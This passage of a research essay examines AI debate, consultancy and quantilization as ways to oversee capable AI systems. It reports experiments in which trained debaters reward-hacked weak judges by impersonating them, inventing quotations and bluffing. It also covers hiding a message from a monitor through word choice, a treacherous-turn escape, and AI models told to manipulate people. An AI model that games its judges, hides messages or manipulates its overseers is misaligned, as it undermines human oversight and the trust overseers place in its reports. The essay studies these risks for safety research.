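Consultancy can beat debate if the consultant happens to be right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o and a smaller model as judges of disputed claims about Covid-19 and climate change. A consultant defending the right answer raised the judges' accuracy more than a debate did, but one defending the wrong answer lowered it sharply. Debate was steadier, giving up some of the benefit of an honest adviser to limit the damage from a dishonest one.

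### What happens when both sides train to win

Debate is meant to be a training method, so the most relevant experiments keep training the debaters and track how accurate the judge remains. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this with mathematics problems similar to those in a demanding American school competition. The same model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticized it. The judge, a weaker model that did not change during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes that said she was right, and Bob's was the share that said she was wrong.

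Without Bob, training led to overoptimization. The judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to declare problems flawed, to write in an authoritative tone, and to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained an impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

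With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. The stability matters more than the modest two-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

But this result depended on limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues conclude that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious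 objections.

The critic is therefore a source of manipulation as well as a defence against it. Kenton's team had told Bob to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding lost him the reward. Developers who use debate to catch a dishonest solver may end up with an honest solver and a dishonest critic. That may be acceptable if they use only the solutions, but here the same model played both roles, and it is unclear whether dishonesty learned in one would spread to the other.

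How much a critic helps also depends on the judge. Kenton's team weakened theirs by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed routinely. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and put his accusations in capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, even though she started using capital letters too. A solver trained with this rebuttal and the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained with a critic, no rebuttal and the normal judge.

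Two side experiments bear on whether useful argument or manipulation comes first. In one, Kenton's team rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. He improved only slowly, although a separate test showed he had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. He evidently knew more than he could convey to the judge, so a debater may need to be well above the judge's level before its knowledge helps.

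In the other, they trained on only a fifth of the problems. A model rewarded for right answers then did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised, while a model rewarded for the judge's approval kept most of its advantage. Kenton's team suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If that holds generally, a system can learn from a few examples how to exploit a judge on any question, which would favour manipulation.

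### Does the critic need training?

The case for debate assumes that the opponent must improve along with the debater it opposes. The research group Arcadia Alignment questioned this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored every combination. From these scores, the group could calculate, without training any models, how accurate the solver would be if each side chose the best of any number of drafts.

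On programming problems, choosing solutions only for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On formal mathematical proofs, a critic also helped, but a rebuttal made the results worse. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made no measurable difference on average. By this test, a critic is enough even if it isn't strongly optimized to win.

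In preliminary runs, however, Kenton's team found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The results may differ because of the amount of optimization pressure. A solver that chooses among 20 drafts has little chance to learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas one that trains against it for thousands of rounds has plenty. Arcadia Alignment also saw accuracy begin to decline in some cases with a critic as the solver chose from more drafts. Its researchers treat this only as a possible sign of overoptimization.

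The other recent failure of debate training was different. Guan and Hou trained models on the prover-estimator version of debate, but the prover's behaviour barely changed and its average reward stayed near or below zero. The estimator's guesses in a sample debate were all close to 50%. The same happened with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They blame a mismatch between incentives and training, which is a real obstacle for debate because the best strategy in theory can still be too hard to find in small steps. But the debaters never became strong enough to show whether stronger debaters help or harm the judge.

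### Chains of overseers

One plan for overseeing very capable systems is to use a trusted model to supervise a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well this might work. They gave models separate Elo ratings for general ability and for skill at each oversight game. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat while a system is too weak to play it properly, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the system has mastered it.

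They used these curves to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability. On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games out of eleven. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a hidden flaw in computer code and 9.4% for a war game. These rates were lower still when the supervised system was stronger.

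Debate did far better than the alternatives, but a method that fails about half the time is not enough for a safety case by itself. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it comes from a theoretical model of a chain and because the linear trend may not continue beyond the systems that Engels and colleagues measured. For example, a new way to exploit judges could suddenly appear. The finding that supervision gets harder as the gap widens, even with an opponent, is more informative than the figure.

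### Where accuracy turned down

Judges' reliability has already declined with an opponent present, in Kenton's preliminary runs without word limits and, to a lesser degree, with the weakened judge. The debaters were no more than moderately capable, and optimization pressure caused the decline. The upper edge of the band can therefore lie well within the ability of current systems if the judge is weak and the rules are loose.

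In both cases the judge was a language model. Some of the tricks, such as writing comments in the judge's own voice, would probably not fool a person, but others might. People in the political experiments found long lists of claims persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and a debater who confidently invented a quotation could easily deceive a judge who had no time to check it.

No study has yet measured how human judges' accuracy changes as debaters grow stronger. The isolated results with university debaters, GPT-4-Turbo and Opus 4.5 come from different tasks and different kinds of judges. None of these experiments trained debaters on the verdicts of the people who then judged them. The evidence that accuracy rises with debater strength comes mainly from experiments with model judges and stories hidden from the judges, where quotations gave the honest side an advantage it would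 often lack in other settings.

The debaters were also weak by the standards of late 2026. The strongest, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no training in debate, and the models trained to debate were smaller or older. Kenton's debaters solved about three quarters of a set of school competition problems. Liu and colleagues mention that in September 2026 OpenAI reported a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A judge would be far less able to check any step of an argument at that level unaided.

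Most of the experiments with encouraging results applied only mild optimization pressure. Suppose a trick that defeats the judge turns up in one draft out of 100,000. A debater that picks the best of 16 drafts, as Khan's did, would find it about once in 6,000 arguments and wouldn't learn from the success. Reinforcement learning could find the trick once and then train the debater to use it routinely. Arnesen's debaters did learn from their wins, but from only about 15,000 pairs of speeches. Kenton's training went much further, and in that experiment the critic had to be limited to 150 words.

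## Limiting how hard a system searches for a winning argument

The third answer is that developers could keep a very able system safe to listen to by limiting how hard it searches for winning arguments. They wouldn't need to know which tricks work on a judge, or how able a system has to be to invent them.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized this idea as a quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a trusted source of options, and a way of scoring those options. For a debater, the base distribution could be the arguments people ordinarily make, weighted by how likely people are to make them, and the score could be the chance that the judge accepts each one. The quantilizer ranks the arguments by score, discards all but the top fraction *q*, and picks at random from what remains.

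If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As *q* shrinks towards 0, it becomes an ordinary optimizer that always picks the highest-scoring argument in the base distribution.

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of argument *a* in the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The arguments in the top fraction have a total base probability of *q*. To make their new probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by *q*, and it gives every other argument a probability of 0. So for every argument,

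*Q*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm the argument does, which may be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all arguments gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), summarizing Taylor's results, explains that picking from the top 10% can multiply the expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. The proof assumes only that the harm *c* is never negative, so the guarantee covers forms of manipulation that nobody has thought of.

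A quantilizer gets the highest possible average score when no argument may become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. This is because it gives the top-scoring arguments all the probability that limit allows and gives the others none.

A judge who can only accept or reject will give many arguments the same top score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantilizer so that it chooses among tied arguments in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose the judge would accept 5% of the arguments people make, and *q* is 1%. The accepted arguments all tie, so none becomes more than 20 times as likely, although the limit allows 100.

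Quantilization's guarantee requires that harm is never negative, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose half of people's arguments leave the judge slightly worse informed and half slightly better informed, so that on average they do no harm. A quantilizer could still pick only from the bad half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that if the effects missing from the score can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, quantilization has no guarantee and only plain imitation keeps one. Developers therefore have to measure the harm from people's arguments without subtracting the good.

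### How much room the limit leaves

Some invented numbers show when a quantilizer can be both useful and safe. Let *u* be the fraction of base arguments that are useful, *m* the fraction that are manipulative, and *e* the highest acceptable chance of picking a manipulative one. Suppose the judge scores every manipulative argument above every useful one, which is the worst case, and every useful one above the rest.

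The chance of picking a manipulative argument is then *m*/*q*, so *q* has to be at least *m*/*e*. But if *q* is much larger than *u*, most of the top fraction will be useless. Both requirements hold if

*m*/*e* ≤ *q* ≤ *u*.

With *u* = 1/1,000 and *e* = 1/1,000, the result depends on how rare manipulation is among people's arguments:

| Manipulative arguments (*m*) | Smallest safe *q* | Largest useful *q* | Room |
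|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000 | A factor of ten |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | A single value |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | None |

If one argument in 100,000 were manipulative, developers could still set *q* to 1/100 and stay within the accepted risk, but only one in ten of the arguments the system picked would be useful. A judge who can recognize a useless argument could keep asking for another, but would need about ten tries to get a useful one. Over those ten tries, the chance of seeing a manipulative argument would be about 1 in 100, ten times the limit.

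This range for *q* resembles the capability band, but it limits search instead of ability. If search strength is 1/*q*, the lower edge is 1/*u* and the upper edge is *e*/*m*. Both edges depend only on the base distribution. A more capable system may rank the arguments more accurately, but the calculation already assumes that manipulative arguments rank highest. So if developers keep the same trusted source of arguments, the range stays open however capable the system becomes. This is an advantage over schemes that only work if the system is unable to manipulate. But the system can use only arguments that its base distribution might have produced.

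### Best-of-n sampling and training

Best-of-*n* sampling, which many developers already use, gives a similar guarantee. An argument can be chosen only if it is among the *n* drafts, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its base probability. The same bound therefore holds with *n* in place of 1/*q*. Khan's debaters used the best of 16 drafts, so they were at most 16 times as likely to use any particular trick as the model that wrote the drafts.

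For the same quality of argument, a quantilizer is somewhat safer than picking the best of many drafts. The best of 1,000 drafts ranks, on average, at about the top 0.1% of the base distribution. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/500 picks evenly from the top 0.2%, so its picks have about the same average rank. But it makes no argument more than 500 times as likely as under the base distribution, compared with up to about 1,000 times for the best of 1,000 drafts.

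Training a model by reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the number of times likelier each output has become, and averages the logarithm of that number over the outputs of the new model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that for best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is at most

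log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For the best of six drafts, this comes to just under 1.

Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when one argument becomes far more likely. If the original model would produce an attack once in ten million arguments, a trained model with a KL divergence of 1 from it could use that attack about 8% of the time. Best-of-6 sampling has roughly the same divergence but would use the attack at most six times in ten million. Carey similarly notes that methods which maximize a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large losses.

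The penalty still helps. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the trained model ends up further from what the developers want as the penalty weakens and as errors in the reward grow. It also finds that best-of-n sampling comes close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence. Developers who switched from training to sampling would therefore lose little reward at the same divergence, and they would gain a limit that applies to each argument.

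They would lose that limit if they then trained the model on the results. Suppose they pick the best of four drafts, train the model to imitate the winners, and repeat. An argument can be four times as likely as it was at the start after one round, and about a million times as likely after ten.

Selection can also happen outside the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of exploiting a flawed score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompt. A limit on one doesn't limit the others. A team might use a quantilizer but keep rewriting the debater's prompt until the debater wins more often. That is also a search for whatever persuades the judge, and the factor of 1/*q* doesn't account for it.

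### Many small choices

The guarantee weakens when a system picks each message of a conversation separately. Suppose *q* is 1/8 and a debater sends two messages. Each message may be up to eight times as likely as in the base distribution, so a particular pair may be up to 64 times as likely. If the debater had treated the pair as a single option, the limit would have been eight. For *k* messages picked separately, the limit is

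1/*q*^*k*.

With *q* = 1/10 and ten messages, it is ten billion, which is hardly a limit at all.

This matters for attacks that work only in combination, such as a slow series of steps that each seem reasonable. People might say each of these things all the time, even if nobody has ever said all of them in that order. It doesn't matter if each manipulative message does its harm alone, because the expected number of such messages is still at most 1/*q* times what people would have produced, as long as they are equally rare in the base distribution whatever has come before.

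In an extreme case, a debater chooses between two equally common synonyms a hundred times. Each word it chooses is at most twice as likely as in ordinary writing, and a reader would notice nothing. But together the choices can encode a 100-bit message to another AI system that reads the transcript, and that sequence of words may be 2^100 (about 10³⁰) times as likely as it would have been by chance.

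Developers could set one limit for the whole conversation and divide it equally among the messages. If the search may make no conversation more than 10,000 times as likely, each of ten messages gets a factor of about 2.5, which allows little more than choosing the better of two drafts. A debater could avoid dividing the limit by choosing its complete case in advance, but then it couldn't respond to its opponent.

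Allowing fewer messages would also limit the search, because each turn gives the system another chance to select a winning statement. But Irving and colleagues want many short statements, so that the opponent has more chances to object. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well the opponent recognizes an attack in progress.

Another possible limit is myopic training, which rewards a system for the immediate result of each step and not for what the step makes possible later. A debater trained this way would have less incentive to prepare the judge for an attack several turns later, but also less incentive to lay the groundwork for a long, honest explanation.

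### Which failures come first

More optimization pressure can cause new kinds of failure as well as more of the old ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys theoretical problems about AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a measure can fail to improve what it is supposed to measure. All four are versions of Goodhart's law. The list below gives them roughly in the order they tend to appear as pressure rises, with illustrative examples from debate.

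1. Regressional failures come from noise. The judge's rating of an argument is partly luck, so the top-rated argument out of many is usually a little worse than its rating suggests.
2. Causal failures come from pushing on something that only accompanies quality. Good arguments often cite sources, but adding citations to a bad argument doesn't make it good, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
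3. Extremal failures happen when the search reaches arguments unlike any on which the judge was reliable, such as one with 500 citations.
4. Adversarial failures happen when the search finds arguments that work by exploiting the judge. A large enough set of possible arguments is bound to contain some.

Regressional failures are fairly harmless, because the chosen argument is still better than average and developers can correct for noise by adjusting high ratings towards typical ones. Extremal failures can begin suddenly, with little or no warning when the search is weaker. Adversarial failures are even harder to anticipate. A developer who has corrected for noise and finds that everything works may not have searched hard enough to trigger the other failures.

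The order is a rough theoretical generalization, and no experiment described here has followed one system through all four stages. Results at different levels of pressure fit it loosely. The mild selection in Hackenburg's experiment reduced accuracy only slightly, while the much heavier training in Kenton's led to impersonations of the judge. But these were different systems on different tasks, and if a judge has an obvious weakness, such as a bias towards long critiques, a search can exploit it much earlier.

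Some remedies target one kind of failure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the extremal kind in best-of-n sampling. The program that scores answers may be accurate only for typical ones, so the method lowers the score of any answer that looks atypical. In a debate, this would make it harder to win with a bizarre argument, but it would also penalize a sound argument for being original. Averaging several reward models also reduces the problem if the models don't all make the same mistakes, according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*.

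Some evidence suggests that better training methods alone won't be enough. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), optimizing the reward visible to agents reliably raised that reward but didn't improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes made it worse. The paper attributes this to the combination of capable models and an imperfect reward, not to particular training choices.

### Quantilizers on simple tasks

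Early tests of quantilizers used small games. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested programs that moved around a grid. Goal squares were worth 0.9 points per step. One faulty square had a reported reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An ordinary learning program spent nearly all its time on the faulty square and earned a true reward of at most 0.03 per step. Quantilizers, which picked at random among squares with a high reported reward, earned a true reward of 0.05 to 0.38 per step with one goal square and 0.67 to 0.77 with four.

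The number of good options mattered so much because a quantilizer can't distinguish them from the faulty one. With one good option and one faulty one, it picks the good one at most half the time. Quantilization is therefore most useful when there are many honest ways to win and few dishonest ones.

That condition is hard to check for arguments. Everitt and colleagues note that picking at random among many high-scoring plans gives no protection if they all lead to the same faulty square. Similarly, a thousand differently worded arguments might all exploit the same bias in the judge. Everitt's team therefore designed a quantilizer that spreads its choices over different sources of reward, but it needs far too much data and computation to be practical.

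Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people doing them. Each task had a flawed score. In a pinball game, for example, a program could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Programs that maximized the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and quantilizers outperformed them by the designer's real standard. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation in a task involving a hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including the pinball game, which was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

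Some of the shortfall came from practical errors, because Carey's programs had only a few hundred or a few thousand recordings to learn from and copied them imperfectly. But oversight by argument needs a system that can tell people things they don't know, so a method that beats a cheating optimizer but does no better than imitation isn't enough.

### Debaters with a limited search

A 2026 experiment tested quantilizers on debate itself. It improved on the 2018 picture game, in which programs revealed parts of an image to a judge, by adding consultancy for comparison and varying how hard the players searched. The images came from three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothes) and CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles). The experimenters made six datasets by using each collection both in its original form and in a "whitened" form, which removes the simplest statistical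 differences between categories.

Each image had 36 cells. The judge, a small neural network, saw only four of them and gave a probability for each of ten categories. In consultancy, Alice saw the whole image, named a category and showed the judge four cells to support it. In debate, Alice named a category, and she and Bob then took turns choosing the cells. Bob tried to lower the judge's confidence in Alice's category. A program could calculate the players' best moves exactly, so the players did not learn from experience.

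To limit a player's search, the experimenters had it rank its possible moves and pick at random from the best *k*. At the weakest setting, it chose cells at random. They did not randomize the choice of category, since a random category would usually be wrong. Alice's choice at this setting was the category that the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

The table gives the percentage of images for which Alice named the right category. The judge had trained on random cells and did not change during the experiment.

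| Dataset | Weakest search | Consultancy, full search | Four-turn debate, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR10 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

A consultant that searched harder was right less often on all six datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. It increasingly named whichever category it could make look most convincing with some unusual set of cells. Debate's accuracy stayed nearly the same, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its level with the weakest search.

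But even at its best setting, debate was at most 2.9 points better than the weakest search, and on four datasets the gain was less than one point. The weakest search did so well because averaging the judge's opinion over every possible view works well on its own. On the original MNIST digits, the judge was right 60.6% of the time from one random set of cells, while the average over all sets was right 93.5% of the time.

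With a consultant, the judge's own verdict, based on the four cells it saw, at first became more accurate as the search grew stronger, because the cells were more informative. It then became less accurate as the consultant began to exploit the judge. Accuracy peaked 78% to 95% of the way to full strength on five of the six datasets, and kept rising to the end on the sixth, the original digits. On the whitened FashionMNIST images, the judge was right 63.2% of the time at the peak but only 50.6% at full strength, which was worse than the 55.6% it achieved with random cells.

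The idea of a band predicts this rise and fall, with search strength in place of ability. In four-turn debates, the judge's accuracy was highest at full search strength on all six datasets. However, consultancy's peak accuracy was higher than debate's on four of them. A developer who knew exactly where to stop increasing search strength would usually have done slightly better with a consultant, but debate would have been safer without that knowledge. The comparison is a little unfair to debate, because Bob chose half of the judge's four cells to undermine Alice.

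The experimenters then trained judges on the choices the players made against them, and consultancy no longer did badly. On the whitened FashionMNIST images, when the trained judge could see the consultant's claim, the consultant named the right category 75.5% of the time. Alice was right about equally often in two-turn debates, and 65.5% to 67.5% of the time in four-turn debates. No form of debate clearly beat consultancy. The trained judge mostly believed whatever category Alice named, but its confidence fell when the cells suggested that her claim was false, and this was enough to keep her mostly honest. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, because the players searched only a sample of the possible cells and the judge was a different network.

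The experimenters conclude that Bob mainly kept Alice away from the rare sets of cells that fooled an untrained judge. They found no sign of the advantage complexity theory predicts, that a judge can settle harder questions when an opponent can reply. If they are right, an opponent and a limit on search had much the same effect here, and either could partly replace the other.

They caution that this result may not generalize. Random cells from a picture are informative and seldom misleading, but random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it. The judges were small networks, and the players showed cells without making arguments. Unlike a person of limited skill, each player also predicted all the later moves perfectly, even when its own moves were partly random. The judge's ability seems to matter more in debates conducted in language. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found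 in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

Human judges probably fall between the two kinds of judge in the experiment, because they can learn from experience but developers cannot retrain them against every new tactic. The decline with the unchanging judge is therefore a realistic concern for consultancy, though the size of the decline depends on a toy task.

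### Whose arguments to trust

Quantilization replaces the problem of recognizing manipulation with that of finding a trusted source of arguments, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such a source would come from. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten million of its arguments is manipulative, developers testing a source would have to examine about 30 million and find no manipulation. At the pace Christiano imagined for ten people writing short questions, producing that many would take about fifteen years, and somebody would also have to recognize any manipulation among them.

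A model that imitates people could produce arguments faster, but a quantilizer needs a variety of arguments to choose from. If the model predicts very accurately what a particular person would argue in a particular situation, it will give nearly all the probability to one argument. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but much of it would come from the model's own mistakes, which nobody has reason to trust. Drawing on many different people would give variety that doesn't depend on those mistakes.

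It would also bring in manipulative people. Suppose one ordinary argument in 100 is deceptive and the tolerable rate is one in 1,000. Imitation without any selection is then already ten times too risky, and any selection could make it worse. The bound is useful only against kinds of manipulation that people use much less often than the supervisors can tolerate. That probably includes attacks that disable a reader's judgement, since people so seldom produce them, but it doesn't include selective quotation or overconfident claims.

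Quantilization is therefore much better suited to raising *N*, the ability at which non-rational influence succeeds too often, than to raising *D*, the ability at which deception succeeds too often. *D* is probably the lower of the two, so deception would still become a problem first, and the judge would still need an opponent to expose it. In principle the two methods complement each other, because the limit on search could keep out attacks too strange for an opponent to explain while the opponent dealt with ordinary lies.

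The choice of people also matters if the system does more than argue. A quantilizer might hand its task to an unrestricted optimizer, which could then search without limit. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid this if its base distribution treats such delegation as bizarre, but *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. The worry is serious for a system that does AI research, like the one in Buhl's sketch, because AI researchers routinely build powerful optimizers. A base distribution that imitates them would treat building one as ordinary.

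### What the limit costs

Safer designs can make AI systems perform worse, as Google DeepMind researchers note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They recommend measuring this trade-off in conditions as close as possible to real use and looking for ways to make safe designs perform better.

Limiting the search could make a system much less useful for oversight. With *q* = 1/1,000, a quantilizer based on people's arguments is about as good as the best of a thousand human attempts. That may be excellent for explaining a passport rule. But suppose a correct argument has ten steps, and a person would think of each one only one time in ten. People would then produce the whole argument once in ten billion attempts, and a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 would almost never find it. The questions on which people most need superhuman help probably have the smallest *u*.

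Developers could instead use a capable model's own arguments as the base distribution. This would raise *u*, but the bound would then be relative to how often the model already manipulates. If earlier training had taught the model to mislead, a quantilizer would preserve that behavior and might make it more frequent.

Limiting the search sacrifices little when cheating scores only slightly better than honest play. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which a program learned to circle for bonus points instead of finishing. Circling scored about 20% more than winning the race, so a quantilizer that accepted a 20% lower score could probably choose among many ways of winning. Something similar could be true of debates in which the honest side has several good arguments.

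It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer for difficult tasks. When *q* is fairly large, developers can generate a batch of outputs, score them and pick at random from the best. When *q* is very small, this takes too many outputs, and they would have to train a system to aim for the top fraction directly. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who works on a related proposal for cautious AI systems says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. One suggestion is to train a second system to bet on whether each output came from the quantilizer or the base distribution, and to penalize the quantilizer when the two are too easy to tell apart. The guarantee would then cover only the differences that the second system can learn to spot, instead of every possible harm.

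Developers can limit how hard both sides of a debate search, and they may need to do so evenly. In the image experiment, strengthening the search of Bob, the critic, made the category named by Alice, the solver, slightly more accurate on most datasets, but it made the judge's own verdict less accurate. Strengthening Alice's search improved the verdict. If developers rely on the judge's verdict, restricting the solver but not the critic would be a bad combination.

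Companies can't impose limits on each other in the same way. Training for approval can make answers more popular without making them more correct, as it did in Wen's experiment. A company that optimized less for approval would lose that popularity to its rivals, and customers couldn't easily see what they got in return. The pressure is weaker for a system used only to check a company's own research, because nobody outside rates its arguments. Even there, a slower or less helpful system delays the work.

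Lowering *q* is an easy way to recover lost performance. *Embedded Agency* points out that each reduction may seem to improve the results while the risk grows, until the method fails, perhaps suddenly. A company that fell behind would have a reason to lower *q* after every success, and it would learn little from those successes about how close the method was to failing.

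## Would anyone notice when manipulation began to work?

Word limits, opponents and limits on search are useful only if developers can tell when they are no longer enough to prevent manipulation. Developers need some warning before anything important depends on a manipulated verdict, even if they don't know exactly how capable a system must be for manipulation to work.

### Warning signs during training

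In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that a debater that learned to "hack" the judge's mind might start to win every time it spoke first. The same model often plays both sides in training, so its overall win rate stays at 50% whatever it learns. But a message that overpowered the judge before the opponent could reply would show up as a run of wins for the first speaker.

Speaking order normally gives one side some advantage. The first speaker had it in Liu's experiment with detective stories, and the second player had it in the 2018 game with handwritten digits. Developers therefore have to look for a sudden change from the usual pattern. Irving's team suggest correcting an unfair order by having both sides speak at once, but this would also hide any such change. They also suggest holding each debate twice with the order reversed, which would keep the change visible if the judge gave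 a separate verdict each time.

A trick that works equally well from either position would not produce a winning streak, because both copies of the model would use it and each would still win half the time. Such a streak is easier to see when the two sides have different jobs, as when Kenton's critic began winning on almost every problem in the runs without a word limit.

Irving and colleagues also suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. By the end of a debate, one more statement should make little difference, so if the judge still sides with whoever spoke last, the debate isn't working. A judge who weighs evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way the next statement will shift their opinion, because they would then have a reason to shift it already. So if a judge is 60% confident in Alice after each of her turns and 40% after each of Bob's, something other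 than evidence is changing the judge's opinion.

Developers can check both signs without knowing the right answers. But the second is better at revealing a confused judge than a successfully manipulated one, because a judge whom one side has thoroughly deceived may settle on the wrong answer early and stick with it.

Irving's team acknowledge an important exception. Supervisors can notice a winning streak only if they are still in charge after several wins. If the first successful manipulation persuades somebody to free the system, there will be no streak. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to.

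How likely anyone is to notice depends partly on how the system learns to manipulate. A system that learns by trial and error has to win with a trick many times before using it routinely, and those wins leave evidence. But one that can plan might work out an attack and save it for a debate that matters.

How much a system can gain by manipulating a judge also depends on what the judge controls. A judge who can only name the winner of a physics debate can give it little except reward, but a developer who controls its internet access can give it much more. Companies could assign these jobs to different people.

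### Why a clean record proves little

The most direct way to find the upper edge is to count how often judges accept wrong answers, but that requires knowing which answers are wrong. Kenton's team could see accuracy collapse only because they had the answers to the mathematics problems. Without those answers, the judge's rising approval would have looked like successful training.

Developers could test for manipulation by mixing questions with known answers into the real ones, but the results may not carry over to other subjects. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told AI models to push people towards bad choices, for example about simulated investments or dietary supplements. Success in one area did not predict success in another, and the models were least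 effective on health. A low rate of manipulation in mathematics debates may therefore reveal little about manipulation in debates on whether a safety scheme works.

King also distinguishes a model's efficacy, or how well it changes minds, from its propensity, or how often it uses manipulative tactics. A model that is good at manipulation may still manipulate few verdicts if it rarely tries. Suppose a debater tries to manipulate the judge in 2% of debates and succeeds in a quarter of those attempts, so that it manipulates 0.5% of verdicts. If a change in training made it try in every debate, that rate could rise fiftyfold, to 25%, without the debater becoming any more capable. In the nine studies, models used manipulative tactics most often when the researchers explicitly told them to.

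Asking the judges doesn't solve the problem either, since a successfully manipulated judge will report being convinced. In Hackenburg's experiments, people's suspicion that they had heard lies was almost unrelated to how many false claims they had heard.

People's reports may also not reveal a growing attachment to an AI system. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes trials with 3,534 people over about a month. The researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to make them more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants came to want more of the AI's company even as they enjoyed it less. A developer who asked only whether users liked the assistant would have seen its appeal fading and missed their growing dependence on it. Attachment was strongest to moderately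 relationship-seeking models, so the assistant that most obviously seeks a relationship isn't necessarily the most worrying.

Rare attacks can escape even a careful test. Let *p* be the chance that a debater successfully manipulates the judge in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no manipulation in 300 of them is

(1 − *p*)^300.

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. After 300 trials without any manipulation, developers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 real debates could include 100 manipulated verdicts. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit on the rate is three divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

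Even this assumes that the testers recognize every case of manipulation. If they recognize only half, they need twice as many trials. If they never recognize a particular kind, no number of trials is enough.

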